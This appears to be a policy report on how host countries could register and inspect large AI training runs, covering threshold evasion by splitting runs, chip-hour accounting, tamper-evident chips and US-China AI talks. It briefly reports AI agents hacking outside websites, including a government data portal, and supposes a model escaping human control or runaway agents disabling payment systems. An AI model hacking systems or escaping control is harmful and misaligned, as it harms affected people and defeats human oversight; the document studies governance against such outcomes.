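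Norway asks more about what its data centers do. The digitalization ministry's regulation on data centers (Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet, *Forskrift om datasenter*, 2024) requires operators to register with the communications regulator, Nkom, before they start, though they don't have to wait for approval. They report their location, power subscription and services, any public bodies among their customers, and the share of their electricity that will go to cryptocurrency mining. The original form has no equivalent question about electricity for AI.

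By January 5, 2026, 88 data centers had registered in Norway, and eight of them used between 30 and 100 percent of their electricity for cryptocurrency mining, according to Stortinget's *Innst. 140 S (2025–2026)* (2026), a parliamentary committee report. Norway could collect similar data on AI by adding one line to the registration form.

Since July 2026, Norwegian operators have also had to keep their customers' names and contact details and the location of their equipment. CMS's *Changes to the Norwegian Energy Act and the Norwegian Data Centre Regulation* (2026), a law firm's note, explains that Nkom, the police and the security authorities can obtain this information about specified customers under certain conditions. The firm expects little extra cost for operators. A shared registry would probably need a new legal basis, because a power to request information about specified customers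 doesn't allow the authorities to send Japan a list of all large customers.

Finland may soon have a broader register. Under a bill of October 29, 2026, operators would report a site's intended use, who controls it, and the countries from which staff maintain it remotely. The register would include planned sites and start in April 2027, according to Legal 500's *Data Centre Register Proposal* (2026). It would cost each company that files a notification an estimated €10,000, according to Hannes Snellman's *Finland Proposes New Data Center Register* (2026). But the Finnish agency would not be able to inspect the sites.

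Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would require larger data centers to manage security risks and report serious incidents, but not to report what their customers compute.

AI laws mostly place duties on developers. The EU AI Act requires a developer to notify the Commission when a model meets the Act's compute threshold. Schwab and colleagues note that California's SB 53 includes duties related to catastrophic risks and critical safety incidents. Neither law gives host countries a list of the sites where a developer trained its model.

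| Rule | Who reports | Applies from | Does it cover AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU energy database | Data center operators | 500 kilowatts of computing equipment | No separate category |
| Norway's register | Data center operators | Any size if they sell data center services; above 0.5 megawatts for their own use | No, only cryptocurrency mining |
| British bill, as introduced | Data center operators | 1 megawatt, or 10 for a company's own use | No |
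| EU AI Act | Developers | 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | Developers | 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Yes |

The United States once planned to combine the two kinds of report. President Biden's 2023 executive order required reports on large training runs and on clusters that had fast internal connections and could perform more than 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. That threshold equals about 100,000 H100 chips at theoretical peak, ten times the illustrative limit for registration in the common package. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari thinks the order showed that cloud companies could file such reports, but nobody tested whether companies with a reason to cheat would report accurately.

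### How splitting hides a run

Suppose a developer trains a model on 100,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second. Together, the chips perform 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations per second and reach a total of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

Now suppose half the chips are in Arland and half in Belmark. After 29 days, each country has hosted 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. If the inspection duty begins at 10<sup>26</sup> and each government counts only the operations on its territory, neither will inspect the run. If the run were split equally among five countries, each would host only 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

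The rule should therefore apply to the whole run, wherever it takes place. An honest developer would then declare it, but the hosts would still need a way to check the total, such as a shared run number. A joint office would automatically issue the number to the developer before training began, and the developer would give it to every operator it used. In this example, the operators in Arland and Belmark would each report about 35 million chip-hours under run 417, and the office would add them up to 69 million, which is about 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

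The reporting limit has to be far below the inspection threshold, or the office will receive no reports to add up. If every operator reported each customer that used more than 1 million chip-hours in twelve months, or about 1.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a developer would have to divide a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations among at least 70 operators to avoid all reports. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, the limit would affect only customers that spend more than $2 million a year.

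This limit should apply to customers, since an operator may not know whether five jobs belong to one training run. Customers would divide their chip-hours between numbered runs and other work. If a company had no run number but used 80 million chip-hours across the five hosts, the office could ask what it had used them for.

AI laws have a similar gap in incident reporting. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of SB 53 and the EU AI Act that found no mechanism for combining related incidents that are each too small to report.

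### The smallest useful record

The joint office could be part of the small secretariat that the hosts would need anyway to check each other's permits. The registry would need eight fields, updated monthly during a run.

| Field | Who supplies it | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Run number | The joint office | All member governments |
| Developer and parent company | The developer | Hosts of the run and the joint office |
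| Registration number of each chip cluster | The operator | That cluster's host and the joint office |
| Type and number of chips used | The operator | That cluster's host and the joint office |
| Chip-hours during the month | The operator | That cluster's host and the joint office |
| Total operations so far, at all sites worldwide | The developer | The joint office; all members above 10<sup>26</sup> |
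| Earlier runs on which the model builds | The developer | The joint office; all members above 10<sup>26</sup> |
| Digital fingerprint of the finished weights | The developer | The joint office and the evaluators |

The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the model's weights file. Changing the file changes the code, so evaluators can check that they are testing the model from the registered run. According to Scher and Thiergart, one of the main difficulties in international testing is confirming that evaluators have the right model.

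The record leaves out the training data, the code and the model's design. Inspectors might need some of this for a particular investigation, but the office doesn't need it to add up chip-hours.

#### Avoiding double counting

Several companies may report the same chips. At a site like Stargate UK, the data center company, a cloud company and the developer could each report 50,000 chips. If the office added the reports together, it would count 150,000.

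Under Norwegian law, if several companies at one site qualify as operators, each has its own legal duties, and they can't transfer those duties to one company by contract, according to Legal 500's *Building For Compliance, Not Just For Capacity* (2026). Under similar rules, several companies could report the same computing to the registry. The hosts should therefore name one reporter for each fact. The landlord would report the building and its power, and the company that assigns jobs to the chips would report the chip-hours. The registry office would compare those chip-hours with the developer's worldwide total but would not add the two together.

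The cluster number also makes it possible to check total reported use against the cluster's capacity. A cluster of 10,000 chips can supply at most 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the reports for it add up to 9 million, somebody has made a mistake or counted the same work twice.

Versions of a model can also cause double counting. Suppose a developer spends 7 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations on a base model, then another 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> on version A and 1 × 10<sup>25</sup> on version B. Version A's total is 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup>, which is above the threshold, and version B's is 8 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The office should include the base model's operations in both totals but count them only once when it adds up all the computing the developer has used.

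#### Protecting trade secrets

A competitor could learn a lot even from this short record. A large run that ended in March might mean a new model in the summer, and the number of chips would show how much the developer had spent. A spy could use the record to find the buildings where the best weights are stored.

Data center operators also can't report what their tenants won't tell them. The Uptime Institute, which advises the industry, points out that operators that rent out space need their tenants' help to meet the EU reporting duty. It proposes that the company running the computing equipment report directly to the database under a unique, anonymous identifier. The joint office could use the same method and keep the list linking identifiers to company names on a separate system. Officials would open the list only if a run crossed the threshold or the reports didn't match.

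The public could see totals four times a year, as the Finnish bill proposes for its register. But if only one developer completed a large run in a quarter, the total would reveal the size of that run. The office should combine quarters until the figure covers at least three developers.

### False reports and hidden customers

A developer could underreport the computing it used. Ansari found no independent technical way to verify the computing totals that companies report in the EU, the United States or Britain. A shared registry would improve on this by comparing the developer's figure with one from its cloud company, which bills for every chip-hour and has little reason to hide its income.

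The comparison isn't exact. Suppose operators report 80 million chip-hours for a run and the developer declares 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. At the assumed 40 percent of peak speed, those chips would have performed about 1.15 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. But the developer could say, perhaps truthfully, that its chips reached only 28 percent. Hosts could avoid this dispute by defining the threshold in chip-hours as well, with a conversion rate for each type of chip. A run would then face inspection after 69 million H100 chip-hours, however efficiently the developer had used them.

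The operator may be the same company as the developer, or may help a valued customer lie, so the host could check the operator's figures against power records and chip deliveries. Scher and Thiergart also suggest interviews, whistleblower programs, and rerunning part of the declared work in a data center that both sides trust. Fines would discourage some false reports. Norway can already fine a company up to 5 percent of its revenue for breaking its data center rules, and Nkom can inspect sites, according to Datacenter Forum's *The new data centre regulation*.

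Intermediaries are a more common problem. A cloud company may rent chips to a reseller, which rents them to a software company that works for somebody else. Legal 500 explains that a company that only rents space to provide its own software services usually isn't an operator under Norwegian law. The Norwegian register may therefore omit the company that decides what the chips compute.

Some customers also hide their identities. The Norwegian Government's *An industry that contributes to a more secure and prepared Norway* reports that foreign states have posed as legitimate businesses to rent servers in Norway, then used the servers to attack targets there and abroad.

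Hosts could require each reseller to pass the final customer's name and parent company to the operator once that customer had used 1 million chip-hours. This would catch a developer that bought capacity through two subsidiaries. It might miss a developer that used companies with no visible connection. However, a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would cost about $140 million at $2 per chip-hour, and an operator should be able to find out where a new company got that much money.

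### Many sites and missing hours

Even a host that counts all of one operator's chips together could miss a developer that rented 5,000 chips from each of twenty small operators, because no single operator would have enough chips to register. Scher and Thiergart warn that governments may have to monitor sites of this size if a developer is trying to hide a run. The customer reports would close much of this gap, because each site would have to report after the developer had used 1 million chip-hours there. A developer using all 5,000 chips at a site would reach that threshold in a little over eight days.

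The registry still couldn't prove that there were no hidden runs. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which an operator records what its chips did and inspectors check that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. A cluster of 10,000 chips supplies about 88 million chip-hours a year, and a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations needs 69 million, so the operator has to account for only a little over a fifth of the hours to rule out such a run at that site.

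If the five hosts had a total of 1 million chips, they would supply almost 8.8 billion chip-hours a year. Operators would have to account for more than 99 percent of those hours, including the hours when chips were idle or broken, to rule out a single run split among all the sites. Software that guesses what chips are doing wouldn't be accurate enough to cover the hours operators couldn't account for, and Ansari reports that it becomes less accurate when a customer spreads training across providers.

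The hosts can't get records of computing outside their borders on their own. If half of run 417 took place in Texas, operators in the host countries would report only 35 million chip-hours. The developer's worldwide total would be the only evidence of the rest, unless the American operator or the US government agreed to share its records.

### When a run has no clear end

The registry works best for one large job with a start and an end, but developers now do much of their training in stages. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful behavior more likely. Generating the attempts uses chips in much the same way as serving customers does.

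A developer could train a base model in Norway with 7 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, have the model generate attempts in Japan with 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, and adjust the weights in Canada with another 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The run would total 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but the Japanese operator might believe that its customer was only serving a model.

The hosts can fix part of this by clearly defining what counts toward a model's training compute. SB 53 includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and the registry could do the same using its field for earlier runs. The hosts should also count the compute used to generate attempts for training, because otherwise a developer could keep a large part of the work out of the total. If a company keeps training the same model with no end date, it could update the record every quarter.

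Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a larger model's answers, is harder to count. A small model trained with 10<sup>25</sup> operations may learn much of what a model trained with ten times as many can do. The record should name the larger model so that evaluators know to examine the small one more closely. Adding all of the larger model's training compute to the small model's total would bring into the registry many harmless models that took little compute to train and used only a few of the larger model's answers.

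After training, a model can often solve harder problems if it has more computing time to work on each answer. A record of training runs can't measure this improvement, so evaluators would have to test the model with different amounts of computing time.

Scher and Thiergart describe a way to keep some sites from being used for ordinary training. An operator could connect chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to everything else. The slow links could carry text to users but not the much larger amounts of data that ordinary training needs. Hosts could excuse such sites from most run reports. They would still need some customer records, because a developer could use the sites to generate attempts for reinforcement learning done elsewhere.

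### Thresholds that age

A fixed number of operations becomes a worse measure of danger over time. If better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given ability every year, a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 2026 would take 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> in 2028, so a developer could build an equally capable model without an inspection.

Ansari cites research showing that the computing used to train frontier models doubled about every six months. At that rate, it grows sixteenfold in two years, so inspectors would soon find many more runs above 10<sup>26</sup>, including some no longer close to the frontier.

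Raising the threshold would reduce the inspectors' work but exempt more of the efficient models. Ansari reports a proposal to raise the EU's threshold to 10<sup>26</sup> and review it regularly. The AI Act allows the Commission to change the threshold but has no formula for adjusting it automatically.

The hosts could instead keep the reporting threshold low and decide each year which runs to inspect. They might choose the ten largest runs, plus any run whose model performs as well in tests as the models they inspected the year before. Because the office would already have records of the smaller runs, it could change the selection without asking operators for new information.

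The reporting limit would also become outdated, though more slowly. If the computing needed to train a given model halved every year, one that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations today would take less than 1.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> in a little over six years. A developer could then train it without appearing in the registry, unless the hosts had lowered the limit.

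## Could host rules become part of an international compute regime?

A registry run by five host countries can add up the computing done on their own territory, but if half of a training run takes place in Texas, the registry can't check that half. Checking it would require an international compute regime, meaning rules on the use of AI chips that the main AI powers accept, with a way to check compliance and some consequence for breaking them. No such regime exists, but researchers have proposed several, each of which would give host countries a different role.

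### The main designs

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a system called jurisdictional certification, modeled on aviation, where an international body audits governments and governments oversee the airlines. A new International AI Organization would set minimum standards for civilian AI and certify countries whose regulators enforce them. A country would lose its certificate if its regulator stopped doing so. Members would ban imports of goods that rely on AI from uncertified countries and could also refuse to sell those countries chips. The proposal does not cover military AI.

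Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) proposes that the United States and the allies that control the chip supply chain commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing its benefits widely, and using their control of chips to stop outsiders from undercutting the first two commitments. Its name comes from Atoms for Peace, the American offer of 1953 to share civilian nuclear technology. Ansari describes researcher Haydn Belfield's related plan for a Secure Chips Agreement modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and an agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The American export rules of late 2026 already withhold chips from some buyers, but on the basis of their Chinese customers rather than the safety of their models.

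A third design puts a verified limit on training. Scher and Thiergart, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), asked how the United States and China could check each other's compliance with such a limit, but not how to enforce it. They assumed that both governments seriously wanted an agreement and that either might use all the resources of a state to cheat. Inspectors would have to find the AI chips, confirm that known chips weren't doing a forbidden run, and make sure any model they tested was the real one.

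MIRI's 2025 draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and move every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into a monitored facility. The United States and China would lead the coalition. Its members could act against a country that broke the limit or refused to join, and could disable its AI hardware as a last resort.

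*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes building the checks into the chips. Each AI chip would share a sealed enclosure with a second processor that has access to all the data and instructions going in and out. This processor could confirm that training a model took less than a certain amount of computing, without revealing the exact amount. If somebody tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase the secret keys it uses to sign such statements. It could also destroy the chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

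These chips could enforce rules as well as report on compliance. A chip might be unusable in a very large run without a valid license, or stop working if it hadn't installed an update for three months. Petrie and colleagues leave open who would set the rules. It could be the chip's owner alone or a group of states voting together.

| Design | Who must join | What is checked | What happens to a violator |
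|---|---|---|---|
| Jurisdictional certification | Countries with large markets or important AI inputs | Whether each national regulator enforces common standards | Loses its certificate, and with it exports and possibly chips |
| Chips for Peace | The United States and other countries in the chip supply chain | Whether members regulate frontier AI and keep control of chips | Loses access to chips |
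| Verified training limits | The United States and China first, then every country with many chips | Where chips are and whether they are doing a forbidden run | Left open by Scher and Thiergart; MIRI's draft allows members to disable hardware |
| Chips with built-in guarantees | Chip makers, and the states that have to trust the chips | Location, size of training runs, test results | The chip loses its keys or stops working |

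### What each design needs from a host

The common package would meet some of these needs better than others. The ratings in the table are inferences from the proposals.

| Need | Which designs depend on it most | Does the common package meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Site inventory | Chips for Peace, training limits | Yes for clusters above 10,000 chips, no for smaller ones |
| Legal access | Training limits | Partly; the host's own inspectors may enter, but foreign ones need a further agreement |
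| Trained inspectors | Certification, training limits | Only if hosts also assess each other's inspectorates |
| Trusted reports | All four until chips can report for themselves | Partly; allies might trust them, but China would want its own evidence |
| Power to stop a run | Training limits; built into the chip in the fourth design | No |

Jurisdictional certification fits the hosts' plans best. If the hosts accepted each other's inspections, they would already be assessing regulators by common criteria and suspending those that failed. An international organization could take over the criteria and the assessment files. But the hosts couldn't easily enforce the certification scheme's import ban against the United States, since their own ministries and companies use American models.

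The package falls furthest short of MIRI's training limit. At 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second per chip, a run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations takes about 694,000 chip-hours. A cluster of 16 chips would need almost five years, so the draft can ignore smaller clusters. A cluster just under the package's registration threshold of 10,000 chips would need less than three days. The run would also be too small for operators to report the customer to the hosts' registry, which they would do at 1 million chip-hours, so a host could miss it. Hosts could lower both thresholds later, but they would need many more inspectors.

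Giving hosts the power to pause a training run would be fairly cheap. The permit for a large site could let the government pause a named training job for up to 14 days after a serious incident. If the job used 40,000 chips at $2 per chip-hour, a full pause would waste about $27 million of computing time. The developer could then restart from a saved copy of the model. Operators would object much more to an unlimited power than to a two-week one, so the permit should also state who can order a pause and who pays if the alarm is false.

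Chips with built-in guarantees would eventually reduce the need for inspectors, but not soon. Ansari finds that the methods a treaty would need most, such as tamper-resistant counters and proof of how a developer trained a model, are the least mature. He cites a timetable that would put the counters in most data centers between 2032 and 2034 if work began now. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about one version, which they think engineers could design and test in less than two years and then add to existing chips.

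Nvidia's H100 chips already count their own operations. Hosts could use these counters in the meantime, but they were designed for finding faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against an operator determined to cheat. They may be good enough among allies whose operators cooperate. For a treaty with a rival, he recommends sealed devices that reveal tampering, rather than devices that try to make it impossible, and compares this standard to the IAEA's.

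Petrie and colleagues expected demand for better model security and American export controls to fund much of the early development. But the paper cited the security requirements of the AI Diffusion Rule, which no longer exists. Allied hosts could replace part of that demand by accepting sealed chips as evidence in their security audits.

A host might also want these chips to secure its own access to a model. A developer could install a model on sealed chips that another country controls. The country could then use the model privately, but couldn't copy it or remove its safeguards, and the developer couldn't take it back. After the American directive of June 2026 led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide, a government might accept a good deal of inspection in exchange for this kind of access.

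### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

All four designs eventually need the United States, and a worldwide limit on training also needs China. The two governments discussed AI safety several times in the autumn of 2026. On September 20 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met Chinese officials in New York and proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. The talks left out chip export controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

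Presidents Trump and Xi agreed a few days later to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said the dialogue would meet by November. Before the two presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Bessent planned to talk with Vice Premier He Lifeng about safety protocols, standards for testing advanced models and an emergency line, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026). The emergency mechanism was still not working that week. The two sides were relying on direct contact between senior officials, according to people who spoke to Reuters and were cited by VOA.

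The Shenzhen talks produced more promises about AI than specific terms. The Chinese account mentioned greater cooperation on AI, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, but no written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. On November 20 Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he didn't say what they would cover or when the two governments would negotiate them.

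The announcement was still a change for Trump, who had argued that regulation would help China win the AI race. But he has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

Pressure for stronger measures is growing in the United States. On November 22, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, published an essay warning that people could lose control of AI systems far more capable than themselves. He asked researchers to leave what he called the "default path". VOA reported that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared the essay and called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. A pause would need much the same verification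 as a training limit, but neither Wang nor Ansari proposed a role for host countries.

### Is there a place for third countries?

The terms that the United States and China published in September describe a hotline and a dialogue between the two countries. They don't mention other countries, although AI incidents already affect others. OpenAI acknowledged that its AI agents had hacked into several websites, including an Australian government data portal, but Australia would not be part of the hotline.

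A host could still be useful to both the United States and China. Suppose AI agents break into a Chinese power company, and China traces the attack to a data center in Norway that an American company runs. Beijing calls Washington to ask whether the attack was deliberate. Washington may not know which customer was using the chips, but under the common package Norway would have a record of every customer renting more than a tenth of the chips. Norway could identify a large customer within hours and tell both governments. It would be less help with a small customer, whose name only the operator would have.

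The hosts' incident rules could also help with the wording of the hotline text. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, said the hotline's value would depend on whether the text defines an "incident" and on who sits at each end. The package names three kinds of incident, which the hosts could offer as a first draft of that definition. But its 72-hour deadline would be far too long for a possible attack. A hotline needs a first alert within about an hour, even if the caller knows very little, and a full report later.

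The other half of the package has no equivalent in these talks. Chip controls were off the agenda in September, and nothing since has covered counting chips or visiting sites. Hosts can contribute to the parts of the talks on incidents and model testing, but they have no forum in them to propose a chip registry.

Hosts may also have fewer data centers to inspect. At the same press conference on November 20, Trump threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centers abroad and said his administration wouldn't allow a planned one in Finland. He gave no details and admitted that he hadn't yet told his officials, according to *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (Mollman, 2026). Global News' *Trump threatens U.S. firms building data centres elsewhere with major taxes* pointed to two projects in Canada: a large site that Meta plans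 north of Edmonton and a $10 billion data center in Nova Scotia where Anthropic has signed a long-term lease.

The administration may not carry out the threat, because it conflicts with its own program to sell complete AI packages abroad. A tax on building might also not apply to companies that only rent, as Anthropic plans to do in Nova Scotia. If the tax did cover both building and renting, a host would lose American projects even if it relaxed its safety conditions, and its inspectors would mostly see local companies.

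### From allied rules to a wider regime

The hosts could still begin on their own and proceed in stages. The table gives one possible order, with a test to pass before each new stage.

| Stage | What happens | Test before moving on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. National rules | Several hosts put the package into their permits | Each has a legal right of entry and a year of reports that match chip deliveries |
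| 2. Allied system | Hosts accept each other's inspections and combine their records | Mixed teams find the same problems as local teams, and hosts have dealt openly with any waiver |
| 3. American link | The United States and the hosts exchange records of runs that cross their borders | For a trial run split between Texas and a host, the two sets of records agree within 5 percent |
| 4. Exchange with China | Washington and Beijing warn each other of incidents, then declare large sites and runs | Each has confirmed one of the other's declarations by a method both accept |
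| 5. Common limits | Members agree on a limit, verify it and can stop a run | The members review the limit every year |

The hosts control the first two stages. The third depends on the US government, which might agree because it wants similar information from the hosts. American officials are trying to find out which Chinese companies rent chips abroad, and the hosts' customer records would help them. In return, the hosts could ask for records of the American part of any run that also used their sites. The exchange could start with a few declared runs and exclude military work.

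The fourth stage is the hardest. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), says China cannot accept verification that gives third parties access to confidential model weights and training processes. The United States has little reason to limit its companies by treaty when it can regulate them at home. A first agreement would therefore have to avoid the models. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could begin immediately by counting chips and setting up cameras to show whether any leave the building. These methods require access to the building but not to the weights.

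Confirming what the chips compute is much harder. Inspectors could rerun part of a declared job to see whether the results match, but the United States and China would both have to trust the data center that reran it. Scher and Thiergart think this would be hard to achieve. A third country could host the data center and let American and Chinese engineers check every chip before it was installed. A country outside both camps would suit this role better than Britain, which shares intelligence with the United States.

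Washington and Beijing could also skip the middle stages and make a deal first. They would then need the other hosts' cooperation fairly quickly. Based on the January 2026 count of 15 million H100-equivalents worldwide, about 2.7 million are outside the two countries. One percent of those could exceed MIRI's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about 26 hours. The United States could bind many of these sites through their American operators, but it would need each host's consent to send in inspectors, especially Chinese ones.

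Scher and Thiergart point out that verification is easier when fewer governments have large amounts of AI compute. By that logic, each additional country that hosts a large data center makes a treaty harder to negotiate. Common rules would reduce the problem, because the United States and China could negotiate a single text with five host countries through one office.

### Waiting for a crisis

Host rules may be most useful if a wider agreement comes suddenly. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that better summits won't overcome the present deadlock, and that governments may cooperate only when a crisis makes inaction too damaging. Their examples include AI failures that freeze financial markets and a model that escapes human control. They want governments to have texts, institutions and technical tools ready for such a crisis.

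The researchers compared three earlier crises. After the financial crash of 2008, governments tightened the rules for banks and created the Financial Stability Board. After the WannaCry attack of 2017, in which malicious software locked computers around the world, national cybersecurity agencies gained authority. The COVID-19 pandemic did far more damage but led to few lasting international institutions. The researchers attribute the difference to four conditions present in 2008: the crash hurt the major powers alike, institutions for coordinating a response already existed, experts could establish what had happened, and somebody had the authority to act.

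The common package could help with three of these by giving hosts inspectors who had worked together, records showing which chips a customer had used, and perhaps a legal power to pause a job. Trained inspectors matter because they take a long time to prepare. The EU and the United States needed more than two years to recognize each other's medicine inspectorates after agreeing on the text in 2017, even though those inspectorates already existed.

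Whether a crisis leads to cooperation depends partly on which countries it hurts, and the package can't make it hurt them all equally. If Chinese spies stole an American model's weights from a British site, Washington would probably respond with sanctions, and the theft would make a joint regime less likely. The American and Chinese governments would have a reason to cooperate if a runaway AI agent shut down payment systems in New York and Shanghai on the same day.

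Having a text drafted in advance can save years of negotiation. The United States had a full draft for phasing out hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases, long before governments were willing to adopt one, and they could work from it when they agreed on the Kigali Amendment in 2016. Within five months of the Chernobyl disaster in April 1986, governments adopted conventions on early notification and emergency assistance. The IAEA had already published guidelines on both subjects.

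Wilkinson and colleagues recommend fixing the scope and main duties of such a text in advance and dividing the rest into parts that governments can use separately. The common package already has four parts. If model weights were stolen, a wider group of governments could adopt the security and incident duties within weeks, and if a model escaped during training, the group could add inspections and the 14-day pause. Wilkinson and colleagues also want AI safety institutes to have a formal role and enough money to act in an emergency, which most host institutes still lack.

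Three cases can't establish how often crises lead to good rules, and the researchers describe climate change as another problem that remains unsolved despite years of damage. Events since their paper came out in March loosely fit the argument. The United States and China agreed on an incident channel after AI agents had broken into outside systems, but the break-ins weren't serious enough to get either government to accept inspections. If the first real crisis did irreversible damage, a text drafted in advance but adopted only afterward would come too late to prevent it.

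### How host rules could fail or do harm

The hosts may have too few chips for their inspections to provide much reassurance. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that somebody is secretly training a very dangerous model this year, and the run is equally likely to be on any of the world's chips. If the hosts have a tenth of the chips, inspect them perfectly and find nothing, the chance falls only to about 18 percent. In practice it would fall less, because a developer hiding a training run would choose a country without inspectors.

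A government that has spent five years building a data center inspectorate will be tempted to tell voters that frontier AI is under control, and its parliament may then lose interest in a treaty. Hosts could reduce this risk by publishing, with every report that finds no violations, an estimate of how much of the world's AI compute their inspectors can't see.

Practice among allies may also be poor preparation for a treaty between rivals. An American cloud company in Canada has contracts, a reputation and local staff to protect, so it will usually hand over its billing records. A government that cheats on a treaty can forge such records and order its staff to lie. Scher and Thiergart warn that many verification methods would be hard to defend against such a government. Inspectors trained in Canada would know how to count chips and read access logs, but would have had little practice with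 a deceptive host. The host countries could provide that practice by hiring a team to conceal a training run at a pilot site and seeing whether the inspectors found it.

Chips with built-in guarantees could make much of this work unnecessary. The most influential governments would then be those that can check how factories make and seal the chips. South Korea would matter more as a supplier than as a host, because it makes memory that goes inside the sealed enclosure. A country with a fixed budget might therefore do more for a future treaty by funding research on sealed chips than by training another 20 site inspectors.

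The most serious objection is that allied rules could discourage China from taking part. Asked about the San Francisco Declaration in November, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said China opposed closed, exclusive groupings in AI, according to VOA. If the hosts take their security standard from Pax Silica and send copies of their customer records to Washington, Beijing will have good reason to see their inspectors as part of American export control. The fourth stage would then be harder to achieve because of the same exchange that makes the third attractive to the United States.

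China could also develop rival rules through the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, and even a technical difference, such as the unit used to measure compute, would be awkward to fix later. China's share of the world's AI compute looks more than twice as large in gigawatts as in H100-equivalents. If China's group had counted in gigawatts for years while the hosts counted in H100-equivalents, each side would suspect that the other's unit was misleading.

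The hosts could keep their chip-counting method and inspection checklist separate from Pax Silica and publish both. Chinese experts could then criticize or copy them without joining an American-led group. Hosts could also send Washington only the names of customers that American law already restricts. Beijing would still dislike this, but hosts could defend it more easily than sending every record.
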